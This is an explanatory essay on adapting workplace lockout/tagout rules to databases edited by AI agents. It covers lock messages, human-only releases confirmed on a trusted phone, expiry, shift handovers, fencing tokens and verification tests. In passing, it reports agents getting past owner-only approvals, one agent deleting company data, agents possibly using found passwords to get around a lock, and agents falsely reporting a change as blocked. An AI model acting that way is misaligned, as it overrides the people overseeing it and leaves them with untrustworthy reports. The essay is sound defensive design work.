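The best argument for relying on written instructions is that agents are improving. The company with the 488-million-hour record shows that tags can work when the people who read them are careful and consistent. A sufficiently reliable agent would follow tags better than any worker, because it would not get tired or have a reason to skip steps.

Few studies measure how well agents keep to prohibitions during long tasks. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers. In each trial the model investigated a simulated fault in a web application and, on the second turn, read a policy file with eight rules. Three rules required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or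 the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, Gamage asked the model for a long report on the incident and checked which rules the report broke.

In Gamage's main example, Mistral Large 3 also had descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools to read. It followed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5 and in only 33 percent at turn 16, though it included the incident number every time. This is worrying for anyone supervising an agent, because a reply that follows the visible rules gives no sign that the agent has stopped observing the prohibitions.

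Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules in 363 trials of the same kind, so the decay is not inevitable. The extra tool descriptions raised the failure rate by about 13 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 7 in Llama 3.3 70B. When Gamage replaced the descriptions with neutral text of at least the same length, most or all of that increase disappeared. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the problem, and the cause remains unclear.

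It is uncertain how far this applies to a freeze. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal hostnames", but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether compliance with the second kind of rule decays at the same rate. A model may well follow a ban on deleting data more reliably than a ban on bullet points. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

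However, the long report that Gamage requested made the models more likely to use bullet points, and a freeze often conflicts with the agent's task in a similar way. The billing agent's job is to make orders agree with invoices, which is what the engineer needs it to stop doing.

Gamage also found that restating the rules early enough restored compliance. By his estimate, Mistral Large 3 fell below 50 percent compliance with the bullet-point ban after about 11 turns, and Qwen 3.5 after about 7, though both figures have wide margins of error. Restating the rules resembles the repeated training at the companies where tags worked. A billing agent that rereads the freeze before every update should be more likely to obey it than one that read it an hour ago.

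Of OSHA's four conditions, procedures, training and reminders have rough counterparts for agents, but discipline does not. A worker knows that ignoring a tag may mean losing the job. A company can replace an agent or change its instructions, but the agent won't remember a reprimand from one run to the next unless somebody writes it into the text it is given. The agent's owner can still be disciplined, and an owner who expects to be held responsible when an agent breaks a freeze has good reason to ask for a lock.

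Even much better compliance leaves some risk. Suppose agents kept to a written freeze 999 times in 1,000. A company with three agents and one manual repair every working day would give them about 750 chances a year to break a freeze, and could expect a breach roughly every 16 months. That may be tolerable if a breach means a wrong total that somebody corrects the next morning, but not if it can mean a deleted database.

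The engineer can also test a lock before she starts by attempting a change that it should refuse, but she can't test whether an agent will still be following a tag's instruction at 11:15. And a tag wouldn't stop the 40 queued clean-up jobs, because no agent reads anything before they run.

### A refusal that gives a reason

A lock without an explanation has a different weakness, because an agent can mistake it for a configuration error. A database that rejects an unauthorized change usually returns a short error such as "permission denied", and the agent would get the same error if its account were set up wrongly. Agents often have instructions to fix such problems. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's data while trying to fix a mismatched credential, and an agent that gets an unexplained refusal may likewise look for another password.

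So the engineer should use both. The lock refuses the change, and the refusal itself carries the tag. This puts the tag where OSHA wants it, at the same point as the lock, and the agent reads it at the moment it matters. For the orders table, the message might be:

> **ORDERS LOCKED FOR REPAIR (code: HUMAN-LOCK).** The database refused this change and saved none of it. Ruth Hughes of the database team holds the lock. Ask her about it in the orders-repair channel. The lock covers the 1,200 orders from last night's release and the structure of the orders table, but the shop can still add new orders. She is correcting totals that the release stored in cents. Orders and invoices will disagree while she works, and the invoices are wrong. The expected end is 11:30 on 14 October, New York time, but the lock stays on until she releases it. Stop this task, record it as postponed and tell your owner.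 The lock applies to every account and route, including any that still work.

The name is there for the reasons OSHA gave in 1989 for putting names on locks and tags. Other workers can see whom to ask about the job, and the employer can find that person if the lock is still on after the work should have ended. OSHA also forbids using these locks for any other purpose, because a lock that people see on ordinary cupboards soon stops meaning "do not energize". The software equivalent is an error code that the database uses only for human-held locks. An ordinary program can recognize the code without interpreting the message, so the program that runs queued jobs could return them to the queue and retry later.

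The stated reason must address the specific mistake an agent is likely to make. "Maintenance in progress" would not explain the mismatch the billing agent has just found. Telling the agent that the invoices are wrong might stop it from treating the corrected orders as errors. Its owner also needs to know, because if nobody corrects the invoices before the engineer releases the lock at 11:30, the next hourly run, at 11:45, will put the wrong totals back.

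The expected end time gives an agent a sensible time to retry, so it doesn't have to repeat the request every few seconds. The message has to make clear that the time is only an estimate, or an agent might treat an end time of 11:30 as permission to proceed at 11:30.

The last line matters most when the coding agent could get past a lock on the table by using a password it finds or the hosting company's controls. The engineer then has only the tag, but a cooperative agent that has read it at least knows that getting around the lock is not a solution.

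The owner should use the agent's standing instructions to tell it to stop, record the task as postponed and report it when the database returns the lock code, so that the lock message only has to supply the facts. An agent could reasonably ignore "stop this task" in the message itself, because developers often tell agents not to obey instructions in tool results, where attackers sometimes hide commands. If Gamage's results on formatting also apply here, the agent should keep following a rule that requires a report for longer than one that only forbids another attempt. The message should never contain the command or password that releases the lock, since the agent will read that too.

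## Who may remove the lock

OSHA requires the employee who locked out a machine to remove the lock, with an exception for a worker who has left the site. The lock protecting the engineer's repair of the orders table needs a similar rule, but the database can't verify that the engineer herself is using the account that releases it.

### One person, one lock, one key

A padlock protects a mechanic because the mechanic keeps the key. Only the people doing the work may apply locks, so a supervisor may not lock out a press on a mechanic's behalf and take the key home. Each lock has a name on it and may be used only for lockout, so everyone else knows that a particular person is depending on it.

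*The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), OSHA's manual for its inspectors, describes lockout as personal protection and warns that workers can die when someone removes their locks and restarts the machine without their authorization. Nobody may remove another worker's lock for convenience, or because the worker has stepped away from the machine but is still in the workplace.

The lock message on the orders table names Ruth Hughes, who is doing the work, as the holder. She should place the lock herself, from an account that nobody else uses. If her manager placed it for her, the manager could release it at 11:00, thinking she had finished. If five people log in as "admin", the database will list "admin" as the lock's owner, and any of the five can release it as its owner.

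Agents should not be able to place a human-held lock. Du and colleagues let agents hold the lock on an X-ray instrument, but they require that a human operator can override an agent immediately. When a person holds the lock, no agent should be able to override that person.

### What exclusive control means

OSHA's regulation lets a worker skip lockout on a machine with a cord and plug if unplugging it controls the hazard and the plug stays under the worker's "exclusive control." The regulation doesn't define that phrase, but OSHA's 2008 manual defines it as having the authority to prevent others from re-energizing the machine and being continuously in a position to do so.

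A worker needs both the authority to keep a machine unplugged and physical control of the plug. A mechanic who leaves the plug on the floor and goes to lunch still has the authority, but can't stop anybody from plugging the machine in. An apprentice who holds the plug but must hand it over when the foreman asks has control of the plug but not the authority to keep it out.

OSHA wrote this rule for people working on machines, so applying it to a database extends it. Company policy can give Ruth the authority. But no one can physically guard a database the way they could guard a machine's switch, so the database has to keep everyone else out for the full 90 minutes. That works only if the agents have their own identities, the database can verify that a release comes from Ruth, and the company knows who else could remove the lock.

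### Separate identities for agents

If the coding agent runs on Ruth's credential, the database will accept a release command from the agent as hers. Du and colleagues recommend running agent-written code under a dedicated account with few permissions, and keeping credentials inside the service or tool that needs them, where the agent can't read them. Once the coding agent has its own account, the database can reject its release commands and still accept Ruth's.

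This gets harder when an agent is helping with the repair. Ruth may have asked a coding assistant to write the script that divides the totals by 100. If the assistant works in a window where she has already logged in to the database, it has her access and the lock doesn't keep it out. She could have the assistant write the commands, then run them herself. Or the company could give the assistant an account that can change only the totals of those 1,200 orders and can't release the lock. The lock message should mention the exception, so that a colleague who notices the assistant's changes doesn't conclude that the lock has failed.

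### Confirming that a person released it

Separate accounts don't help if an agent can get into Ruth's. Her laptop probably holds saved passwords and open sessions, which an agent on the same laptop may be able to use. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of the ten models tested got past an approval reserved for the owner in at least one run.

An inalienable human-in-the-loop (I-HITL) is an approval step that an agent cannot take over from the person. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee this if every message between the person and the service passes through a computer that the agent controls, because the service could not tell the person's approval from an imitation. The approval has to end at a trusted device that the agent cannot reach. The service also needs evidence that the device's secret key belongs to that device, such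 as a manufacturer's signature showing that the key was created there.

For the orders table, the release request could appear on Ruth's phone with the name of the table and the time she locked it. She would confirm with her fingerprint, the phone would sign the request, and a small service in front of the database would check the signature before removing the lock. A hardware key that she has to touch would also work, though a key without a screen can't show her what she is approving. The phone must be one that no agent operates, so she couldn't use hers if she had installed an agent that can control her other apps.

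Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype along these lines, called Countersign, for ordinary Android phones and iPhones. Its core logic takes about 800 lines of code for the service and about 150 for each phone app, not counting scaffolding. That is a modest amount of code, but a company still has to add the check to a service, such as a database, before the service will require a phone's signature.

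Du and colleagues also recommend a human confirmation, but they put it in the program that runs the agent. This should catch many ordinary mistakes, but it protects the lock less well, because the approval is only a signal on a computer that the agent may also control. Breckenridge and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent controls the whole computer. The coding assistant in Ruth's own window is much closer to that case than the billing agent, which runs somewhere else and has no access to her laptop.

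Ruth should have to confirm the release but not each of her six batches. Confirming the release takes one fingerprint in 90 minutes, which is almost no effort. If her phone prompted her every 15 minutes, she would probably start approving without reading.

### Counting the overrides

Someone with bolt cutters can always remove another person's padlock. In many databases, an administrator can remove another person's lock with one command, although products differ. Ruth's control is therefore only partly exclusive, and the company can measure how exclusive it is by counting the other people who can remove her lock.

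The company makes its first count of the accounts that could remove the lock before the repair. Suppose it finds nine: Ruth's, those of four database administrators, the table owner's, the deployment system's, a backup program's and the hosting account. The five personal accounts are acceptable if each needs a confirmation on its owner's phone. The other four are more worrying because an agent that can use any of them can get past the lock. The company can suspend the table owner's and deployment system's powers for the 90 minutes and limit the backup program to reading. The hosting account, the kind of access the agent at PocketOS used, needs its own confirmation step.

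The second count is how often people override a lock. OSHA's rule for shipyards, reproduced on FindLaw, requires a continuous log of each lockout with the dates and the names of the employees who applied and removed it. If the two names differ, someone other than the holder removed the lock. Du and colleagues likewise want logs to record who made each request, the state of the lock and any operator override. If a company makes 250 manual repairs a year and administrators override 50 of the locks, people will soon learn to treat the lock as a tag, which warns them but doesn't physically stop them.

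Employers sometimes have good reasons to want to be able to remove a worker's lock. According to OSHA's *Evaluation of proposed modifications to the Bureau of Prisons Lockout/Tagout (LOTO) procedures* (2000), US federal prisons gave inmate electrical workers exclusive control over their locks, so nobody else could restore power to a circuit. The bureau asked to change its procedures because of a possible security risk to staff and inmates. A company has a milder version of this problem, because an angry employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, could lock the orders table and refuse to release it. The company therefore needs an override, but its use should be rare and visible, and no agent should be able to use it.

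### Lending the agent the key

The holder can also give away control of the lock. At 11:15 Ruth has one batch left and a meeting at 11:30, so she could give the coding agent her password and tell it to release the lock when the totals add up.

An agent would check the totals every time, which a person who is late for a meeting might not do. But the totals can add up to exactly $48,000 while the invoices are still wrong, in which case the billing agent's 11:45 run will undo the whole repair. Somebody has to decide whether the table is ready for the agents to return, and an agent told to check only the totals would get this wrong.

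A password is also easier to lend than a padlock key. A mechanic who lends a key doesn't have it until it is returned. When Ruth types her password into an agent's instructions, she creates a copy that may stay in the agent's records for months. The mechanic also has more reason to refuse, since he could lose a hand if someone made a mistake, while Ruth would only have to repair the table again.

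Breckenridge and colleagues point out that people may delegate in this way out of laziness, or so that they can blame the agent afterwards. Their stronger design uses a key that its owner can't copy out of the device, so Ruth couldn't paste it into a message. She could still hand the phone to a colleague, which only a biometric check on every approval would prevent. She could also approve a request without thinking about it, a problem their analysis doesn't cover. OSHA relies on training and discipline for careless workers, and both can work on Ruth.

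The simplest remedy is to make lending unnecessary. The agent can run the checks and send Ruth the results, including any mismatch with the invoices, along with the release request. She can then read them on her phone and approve or refuse the release without leaving the meeting.

### When the holder has gone home

Sooner or later a worker will go home with the key and leave the lock on. OSHA lets the employer remove the lock in that case, but only on conditions that its tutorial OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout* sets out in plain English:

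1. The employer has already written a specific procedure for such removals, trained people in it and made it part of the energy control program. The employer must be able to show that it is as safe as removal by the lock's owner.
2. The employer verifies that the worker is not at the facility.
3. The employer makes all reasonable efforts to reach the worker and explain that the lock is off.
4. The employer makes sure the worker knows this before resuming work there.

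The employer has to inform the worker but doesn't need the worker's permission. The second condition protects a worker who might still be inside the machine. The fourth protects the same worker the next morning, who might otherwise reach into a live machine, thinking it was still locked.

In 1995 OSHA told the manufacturer Honeywell that an employer could not use a master key to remove a worker's lock and had to destroy the lock instead, for instance with bolt cutters. Someone writing a lockout program asked about this in 1999 because the regulation mentions neither method, and OSHA (2000) withdrew the earlier letter. An employer may now use a master key if it meets all the conditions of the exception and only trained, authorized people can get at the key. OSHA explained that safety comes from procedures, training and accountability, whatever tool is used. It kept the stricter approach for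 tags, whose fastenings must not be reusable, so removing a tag always destroys its fastening.

The equivalent of a master key for the orders table is an emergency credential that a few named people can use. OSHA's approach to tags is also useful here. An override should leave the lock visibly broken, with the name of the person who broke it. If the lock simply disappears, Ruth may come back and carry on as if she were still protected.

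The second condition is the hardest to carry over. A mechanic who has driven home can't be inside the press, but Ruth can repair the table from her kitchen. A colleague who wants to release her lock should find out whether she is still changing the table by looking for open sessions under her account, checking when she made her last change and phoning her. If she doesn't answer, the colleague should close her sessions and suspend her permission to change orders.

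Software can enforce the fourth condition better than a factory can. In a factory, someone has to find the worker at the start of the next shift and tell them the lock is off, but a database can reject Ruth's changes until she confirms on her phone that she knows.

The colleague also has to inspect the repair, because OSHA requires a check that the machine is intact before any lock comes off. A half-corrected table doesn't look unfinished the way a press with a missing guard does. If Ruth fell ill at 11:00, 800 orders would be right and 400 wrong. She should therefore record each finished batch alongside the lock, so that the colleague can either complete the last two batches or leave the lock on until she returns.

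### Locks that expire

Many software locks are leases, which expire after a set time unless the holder renews them. Du and colleagues recommend this kind of lock for X-ray instruments, so that it expires safely if the holder fails.

An expiring lock makes sense at the facility because the holder is often a program, which may crash. A crashed program can't release its lock or be contacted, so without an expiry the instrument would stand idle until somebody noticed. An expiry on a mechanic's padlock would be dangerous, because a timer can't detect whether the worker is still inside the machine.

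Suppose Ruth takes a 60-minute lease at 10:00 for a repair that needs 90 minutes. The lease correctly blocks the billing agent at 10:45 but expires at 11:00, leaving the last 30 minutes of the repair unprotected. If the billing agent has been retrying its postponed run every few minutes, it gets in almost immediately and writes the wrong totals back into the 800 orders Ruth has already corrected. She corrects the last 400 and adds up the table at 11:30. The total is $3,216,000 instead of $48,000.

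Without a lock, the 10:45 run would have spoiled only 600 orders. The lease did more harm than good here because it delayed the agent until there was more work to undo. The database also kept accepting Ruth's changes after 11:00, so she had no sign that anything was wrong.

A lock without expiry has the opposite problem, because it can stay on after the work is done. Suppose Ruth finishes at 11:30, forgets to release the lock and comes back at 9:00 the next morning. By then the billing agent will have tried and failed 22 times, from 11:45 to 8:45. If it obeys the lock message and stops its whole task each time, it may also leave the new orders from that afternoon and evening unbilled. Clerks will not have been able to mark any of the 1,200 orders as shipped.

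A lock left on too long is usually easier to live with than one that expires too early. Somebody will notice 22 failed runs and annoyed clerks, and no data is lost. After the lease expired, the table was wrong and nobody was alerted. For data repairs, the lock should normally stay on until a person removes it, and the company should work on shortening the delay.

There are several ways to do this, and they behave differently if the repair runs past 11:00 or Ruth falls ill at that time:

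| Arrangement | The repair runs past 11:00 | Ruth falls ill at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60-minute lease | Agents get in while she works | Agents get in with the repair half done |
| Lease that she renews by hand | She is protected if she remembers | Agents get in when the renewed lease ends |
| Lease that her computer renews | She is protected while it stays connected | The lock lasts until the computer disconnects, then agents get in |
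| No expiry | She is protected | The lock stays until somebody happens to notice |
| No expiry, with alerts and a second named person | She is protected | The second person inspects the table and decides |

If Ruth renews her lease by hand, she has to watch the clock while she checks payment records. An alert at 10:45 would help, but she might be on the phone to the payment company. Automatic renewal would spare her from watching the clock, but it would continue as long as her computer was running, even if she had left her desk. If her laptop went to sleep or lost its connection at 10:50, the lease would run out and the agents would regain access to the table while she was halfway through a batch. A company that uses leases should at least have the database refuse Ruth's changes once her lease has ended, so that she finds out before she does more work.

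The last arrangement is the closest to OSHA's exception. Ruth names a colleague when she places the lock. At 11:30, when she expects to finish, her phone reminds her about the lock. If she hasn't responded by 11:45, the colleague gets an alert, checks for open sessions, tries to call her and looks at the recorded batches. The colleague then confirms the release on a separate device, as Ruth would have done. Agents do nothing in this process except report that they are waiting.

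The drawback is that each extra person is one more who can override the lock, and someone has to be on duty. For a table that ambulance dispatchers rely on, even a 15-minute wait may be too long. That is a reason to lock fewer rows and have the second person standing by from the start, rather than release the lock on a timer, which would still return a half-repaired table to the agents.

Leases remain a good choice for locks that agents hold. If the clean-up agent takes a lock to keep the billing agent out of its way and then crashes, nobody's unfinished work depends on that lock, as long as each deletion is complete in itself.

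### Handing a repair to someone else

Some repairs last longer than one shift, so OSHA requires a specific procedure for shift changes to keep protection continuous. The main principle, which OSHA states in the 2008 manual, is that there must be no gap between when the departing worker removes a lock and when the arriving worker attaches another.

The most direct way to hand over a locked-out machine between shifts is for the arriving worker to put a lock on before the departing worker takes theirs off. Workers can also leave all their locks in place until the job is finished, or return the machine to normal service and let the next worker start a new lockout.

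If the shifts don't overlap, the departing worker can attach a shift transfer device before leaving. This interim lock or tag shows that the worker's own lock is off but nobody has re-energized the machine. The arriving worker attaches a personal lock and then removes the interim device. Some employers instead use a job lock, which goes on first and comes off last, and the people in charge of each shift hand over its key. Either device may name a department, and someone other than the person who applied it may remove it.

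Suppose Ruth has to leave at 11:00 and her colleague Tomas Lind takes over the last two batches. If she releases her lock and he places his 20 seconds later, any agent that is retrying may get through in between. Twenty seconds is plenty of time for a program, given that the PocketOS deletion took nine. The database should either let Tomas add his lock before Ruth removes hers or transfer ownership in one step without unlocking the table. (Two people's locks on one table raise further questions of their own, which belong to group lockout.)

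Starting from scratch is one of OSHA's accepted methods, but it would be a bad choice here. A worker can see that a half-assembled machine can't go back into service, whereas the orders table can go back at 11:00 with 800 orders corrected. The billing agent would then wrongly change those corrected orders.

The transfer device also suggests a better use for a timer. When Ruth's time runs out, the lock could pass to the database team instead of ending. The agents would stay out, the record would show that she no longer holds the lock, and anybody on the team could take it over under their own name. As with a lease, removing a forgotten lock wouldn't depend on one absent person.

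OSHA also requires each arriving worker to verify the isolation personally rather than rely on the word of a colleague or supervisor. Tomas should therefore test the lock himself before he changes anything. He also needs to know exactly where Ruth stopped, because repeating her fourth batch would change 200 orders from the correct $40 to 40 cents each.

### Taking the lock off for a test

A mechanic who has replaced a motor may have to run it before closing the cover. In the 2008 manual, OSHA lets workers remove their locks for such a trial run only when the task needs power, and only for as long as it does. The employer must protect workers throughout the test, because restoring power and then locking the machine out again carries significant risks.

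After her first batch, at 10:15, Ruth may also want to test whether the billing agent will leave corrected orders alone. If she released the whole lock to find out, the agent would write $4,000 back into all 200 orders, and a migration or clean-up job could get in during the test.

Ruth can usually test the billing agent without taking the lock off. A mechanic can't copy a press, but she can copy the table and run the agent against the copy. By OSHA's standard, a test that works on a copy doesn't need power, so she has no reason to remove the lock. The copy only helps if the agent behaves as it would on the real table, so the agent also needs copies of the invoices and its usual instructions.

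If she has to test on the live table, she can unlock a small part of it. She could correct the invoices for five of the finished orders, unlock only those five for the billing agent's account, start one run and check the result. If the agent makes mistakes, she has to repair five orders instead of 200. She can still follow OSHA's order of steps. She finishes or cancels any batch in progress, tells anyone else working on the table to stop, removes the lock from the five orders, runs the test, then reapplies the lock and checks it before going on.

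Putting the lock back on is the step she is most likely to forget, especially if the test went well, so a timer should do it. She can unlock the five orders for ten minutes, after which the database locks them again automatically. If the test needs longer, the database refuses the agent, and she loses a few minutes starting the test again.

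## Stored energy and checking that isolation worked

A lock on a disconnect switch stops new energy from reaching a machine but doesn't remove the energy already inside it. After applying the lock, OSHA therefore requires the worker to release that energy and then check that the machine can't run before starting the repair. The orders table needs both steps too, because work that an agent started before Ruth locked the table can still change it afterwards.

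### The flywheel that was still turning

Some press brakes, which bend sheet metal, get their force from a heavy flywheel that a motor keeps spinning. In the press brake accident described in OSHA's 1989 notice, the flywheel was still turning ten minutes after two workers shut off the power, and the bar they had fitted to it flew off and killed a colleague.

A padlock on the power switch would have made no difference, since the power was already off. A flywheel's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at a tenth of its full speed it still holds a hundredth of its full energy. The notice doesn't give this flywheel's speed, but it was evidently slow enough for two workers to think they could handle it. OSHA called the death a failure to control stored energy, though it cited the paragraph on verification. Some of the notice's other paragraph numbers are wrong, so this may be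 a mistake. Either paragraph fits, though, because a longer wait would have let the energy run down and a careful look at the wheel would have shown that some was left.

OSHA counts a machine as energized if it is connected to an energy source or contains stored or residual energy. Pressure trapped in a pipe beyond a closed valve counts, as does a raised part that could fall. Disconnecting the source doesn't remove this energy, so the worker has to release it or hold it in place. Opening a bleed valve releases pressure, and grounding a circuit discharges it. A block under a raised part keeps it from falling but doesn't remove the energy.

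The worker doesn't have to remove every trace of stored energy. In a letter to a contractor, OSHA (2000) explained that its lockout rule doesn't use the idea of a "zero energy state", because energy that can't injure anyone is not hazardous energy. Ruth can apply the same limit. A clean-up job that deletes only ten-year-old orders can run during her repair without harming it, but a job that deletes dormant customers can't, because one of those customers may have ordered something last night.

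### Work that agents started before the lock

In software, the stored energy is work that a program has already started, queued or scheduled. Ruth should lock the table at about 9:50 so that she has ten minutes to deal with this work before her first batch.

Ruth should start with open transactions. A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together when the program commits them. Suppose one of the clean-up jobs deleted 50 dormant customers and their orders at 9:49 but has not yet committed the change. Everyone else still sees those orders. Many databases check an account's permission when it makes each change and not when it commits, so withdrawing the permission at 9:50 won't stop the job from committing at 9:55 and removing the orders. She should list the open transactions that have touched orders, give them a minute or two to finish and cancel the rest. The database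 then undoes the canceled transactions' changes.

The clean-up agent's 40 queued jobs can finish or wait. If each takes 30 seconds and they run one at a time, emptying the queue takes 20 minutes. Pausing the program that runs them is faster, and works like the block under the raised part. But the jobs will still be in the queue at 11:30, and each may list records that the agent chose before the repair. The agent's owner should discard the old jobs and have the agent build new ones from the repaired table.

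The billing agent's next run is due at 10:45, so its owner should suspend the schedule. Some schedulers start any missed runs as soon as somebody switches them back on, so the owner needs to check for this before Ruth releases the lock.

Automatic retries are more awkward because the lock itself causes them. Many programs repeat a refused request after a pause, so requests may pile up during the repair and all go through when the lock is released. These programs should treat the lock's error code as a reason to postpone the whole task, and Ruth or the owners should cancel any pending retries before she releases the lock.

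Credentials can also keep working after the permission behind them is removed. Some services accept any unexpired access token with a valid signature, without checking whether the account still has the permission. Such a service would accept a one-hour token issued at 9:45 until 10:45. The company can revoke the token if the service checks a list of revoked ones. It can also replace the key that signs the tokens, though this cuts off everyone else whose token depends on that key. Otherwise Ruth has to wait for the token to expire, unless the table itself refuses the service's change. She also needs to close any database connections the agents opened before the lock.

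Helper agents launched by a coding agent can keep running after that agent is stopped. A helper that started testing a migration at 9:40 might reach the live table at 10:20, long after the coding agent reported that it had paused. If the company runs an agent and its helpers inside one closed environment, called a container, an operator can stop them all with one command. The operator has to search separately for helpers on other computers, which is easier if every helper must use an account the company can trace to the agent that launched it.

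### Fencing tokens

Even after these steps, a request may still be on its way to the database. Martin Kleppmann's 2016 blog post about locks shared by several computers, *How to do distributed locking*, describes an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. A program can also freeze for minutes while it frees unused memory, then carry on as if no time had passed. Checking the lock just before each write doesn't solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the check and the write.

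Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a program acquires the lock. In his example, one program gets the lock with number 33 and freezes until its lock expires. A second program gets number 34 and writes to the storage. When the first program resumes and sends its write with number 33, the storage rejects it, because it has already processed a write with number 34. The storage has to check the numbers because the first program resumes without detecting that its lock has expired.

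The post criticized Redlock, a method of locking across several servers, which had no way to produce a rising number. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), replied the next day. Kleppmann acknowledged some good points in the reply but stood by his conclusions. Some lock software does issue these numbers. Hazelcast, for example, documents a "FencedLock", but the service that the lock protects still has to reject old numbers.

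On the orders table, suppose a clean-up job takes a lock before it deletes anything:

| Time | What happens | Highest number recorded at the table |
|---|---|---|
| 9:48 | The clean-up job gets the lock with number 41 and picks 25 orders to delete | 41 |
| 9:49 | The program running the job freezes | 41 |
| 9:50 | Ruth's lock overrides the job's lock and gets number 42 | 42 |
| 9:53 | The program wakes up and sends the deletion with number 41 | 42 |

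The table rejects the deletion because 41 is lower than 42. This works only if the table records the new number as soon as the lock is placed. In Kleppmann's example, the storage gets the number 34 from the second program's write, but Ruth won't make her first batch permanent until 10:15. If the table got her number only then, it would accept the 9:53 deletion.

Ruth's lock refuses the clean-up agent's account only while it is in place, so the number is needed after she releases it. If the same deletion arrives at 11:31, the account has its permission back and an ordinary check would let the deletion through, but the number check still rejects it because 41 is lower than 42. The number also helps when a late change arrives through a service whose account many programs share.

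The table must also reject changes that carry no number, so every program that edits existing orders has to be adapted to include one. A program could still request a new number, 43, and resend its old list of deletions, which the table would accept. This is another reason to rebuild jobs after the repair.

### How a worker checks a machine

OSHA requires a machine's written procedure to state how workers will test that the isolation holds. The worker first rechecks that the machine is off, that every isolating device is in the right position with its lock on, and that the stored energy is gone. The worker's own lock must be on by this point. In its 2000 letter, OSHA pointed out that the contractor's procedure left out this step.

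The worker then tries to start the machine. If nothing happens, the worker turns the control back to off, a step that Ulonia, a web guide to the regulation, also notes. If the control were left on, the machine could start as soon as somebody restored the power.

A jammed machine may not move when someone presses the start button, even with the power on, so OSHA (2012) recommends a test instrument in such cases. For some hazards a visual check is enough, such as seeing that a safety block is in place or that the sight glass on a pipe is empty.

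A broken voltmeter can give the same reading as a dead circuit. NFPA 70E, a US standard for electrical safety, therefore calls for the worker to try the meter on a known live source before and after each test, as quoted in e-Hazard's *OSHA Replies to Question on Verification for Zero Energy State*. OSHA requires the check after the test for circuits above 600 volts. Under SLAC's *Control of Hazardous Energy* (2026), only a qualified electrical worker with a supervisor's authorization may verify that the voltage is zero.

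In its 2012 letter, OSHA told a safety consultant that workers could not rely on a disconnect switch's indicator lights as proof of isolation. These small lights are wired permanently to the switch and glow when any of its lines is live. OSHA said they could serve as an extra sign that the switch was open, but the worker still has to take a deliberate step to verify isolation.

For electrical work, OSHA also requires the test to be done on the parts people will touch, and generally not at a distant point on the circuit. Power can sometimes flow back into a disconnected circuit from the other end, or a worker may have shut off the wrong circuit.

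### Testing the lock on the orders table

A status page that shows "LOCKED" is like the lights on the disconnect switch. It may be right, but Ruth still has to try a change that the lock should block. The change must be harmless in case the lock has failed. She can set an order's total to the value it already has, though this may update the order's last-edited time, or she can try to delete a dummy order placed among the locked ones.

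Here is one way to do it in the ten minutes before the first batch:

1. Confirm that the test is connected to the live database. A test on the developers' copy would be a test of the wrong circuit. (Hillel Wayne deleted his production database by typing into the wrong window.)
2. Under each account, make a change that should succeed. This shows that the credential, the connection and the test program all work.
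3. Under each account, try a change that the lock should refuse.
4. Repeat the permitted changes from step 2.
5. Read the database's log.
6. Close every connection that the test opened and delete any copies of the agents' credentials.

| Account | Trial change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Every account below except Ruth's | Write a line to a small test table outside the lock | Accepted, both times |
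| Billing agent | Set the total of a locked order to its present value | Refused with the code HUMAN-LOCK |
| Clean-up agent | Delete the dummy order | Refused with the same code |
| Coding agent | Add an empty column to orders | Refused, either with the code or because the account has lost the owner's permissions |
| Deployment system | Add an empty column to orders | Refused in the same way |
| Order service | Set the total of a locked order to its present value | Refused with the code HUMAN-LOCK |
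| Ruth | Set the total of a locked order to its present value | Accepted |

Step 2 serves the same purpose as testing the voltmeter on a live source. Without it, Ruth might mistake a mistyped password or a broken connection for a working lock, because both also prevent the change. She also needs to check the reason for each refusal, because some databases report only that a blocked update changed no rows, and they report the same thing when the order number doesn't exist. If a result differs from the one in the table, she should treat the lock as untested.

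A program should run these trials, because an agent can't be trusted to make the attempt. If Ruth asked the billing agent to try a change, it might read the lock message and decline, or report that the change was blocked without having tried it. The program should use each agent's own credential and, where possible, run on the agent's own computer. An administrator can often act as another account inside the database, but that tests only the account's permissions, not the route the agent uses to reach the database.

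The log should show every refusal and every permitted change under the right account. If a permitted change is missing, the log is incomplete, and Ruth can't rely on it to rule out other changes. If the log is complete, she can check it for changes to the 1,200 orders since 9:50 that she didn't make. She should also reload the orders before her first batch, since any list she made earlier may be out of date.

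If a trial change gets through, she has to find the route it took, close it and run the whole test again.

### Checking again during the repair

Some machines can become dangerous again after the worker has made them safe. For example, a leaking valve can let pressure or gas slowly build up. Where that could happen, OSHA requires workers to keep verifying the isolation until the job is done or the buildup is no longer possible.

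One commenter on the 1988 proposal wanted a stricter rule that barred work until it was certain that energy could not build up again. OSHA refused, because no one can guarantee that a pipe won't leak. The agency accepted that some leakage may be harmless and required employers to make sure that it doesn't approach a dangerous level. In a hydrogen system, for example, that may mean monitoring the air continuously for gas.

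On the orders table, the equivalent of a leak is a new way to gain access. At 10:20 a colleague in customer support might start a refund agent that didn't exist when Ruth ran her tests. Her lock would stop that agent because it blocks everyone except her, but a lock that named only the three agents would let it in.

Ruth's lock is still vulnerable to anything that can change it. At 10:30 someone might issue a new administrator's password to deal with an unrelated emergency. Or the automation that keeps the database in its intended state might remove her rule on the orders table because the rule isn't in its stored description. Her tests at 9:50 could not have detected either of these.

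A program can repeat the trial changes every five minutes and alert Ruth's phone if one succeeds. The database can also send an alert whenever somebody creates an account, grants a permission or alters the lock. These alerts limit the damage but don't always prevent it, since deleting PocketOS's data took nine seconds, far less than the five minutes between trials.

After each batch, she can also check the data by adding up all the orders she has corrected so far. If every order is for $40, the 800 orders finished by 11:00 should total $32,000. If the billing agent had overwritten the first three batches at 10:45, the total would be $2,408,000. She would know that something had got into the system, and her record of finished batches would show which orders to repair. Without this check, she found the problem only at 11:30 and made it worse by running the whole correction again.

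### What a test can miss

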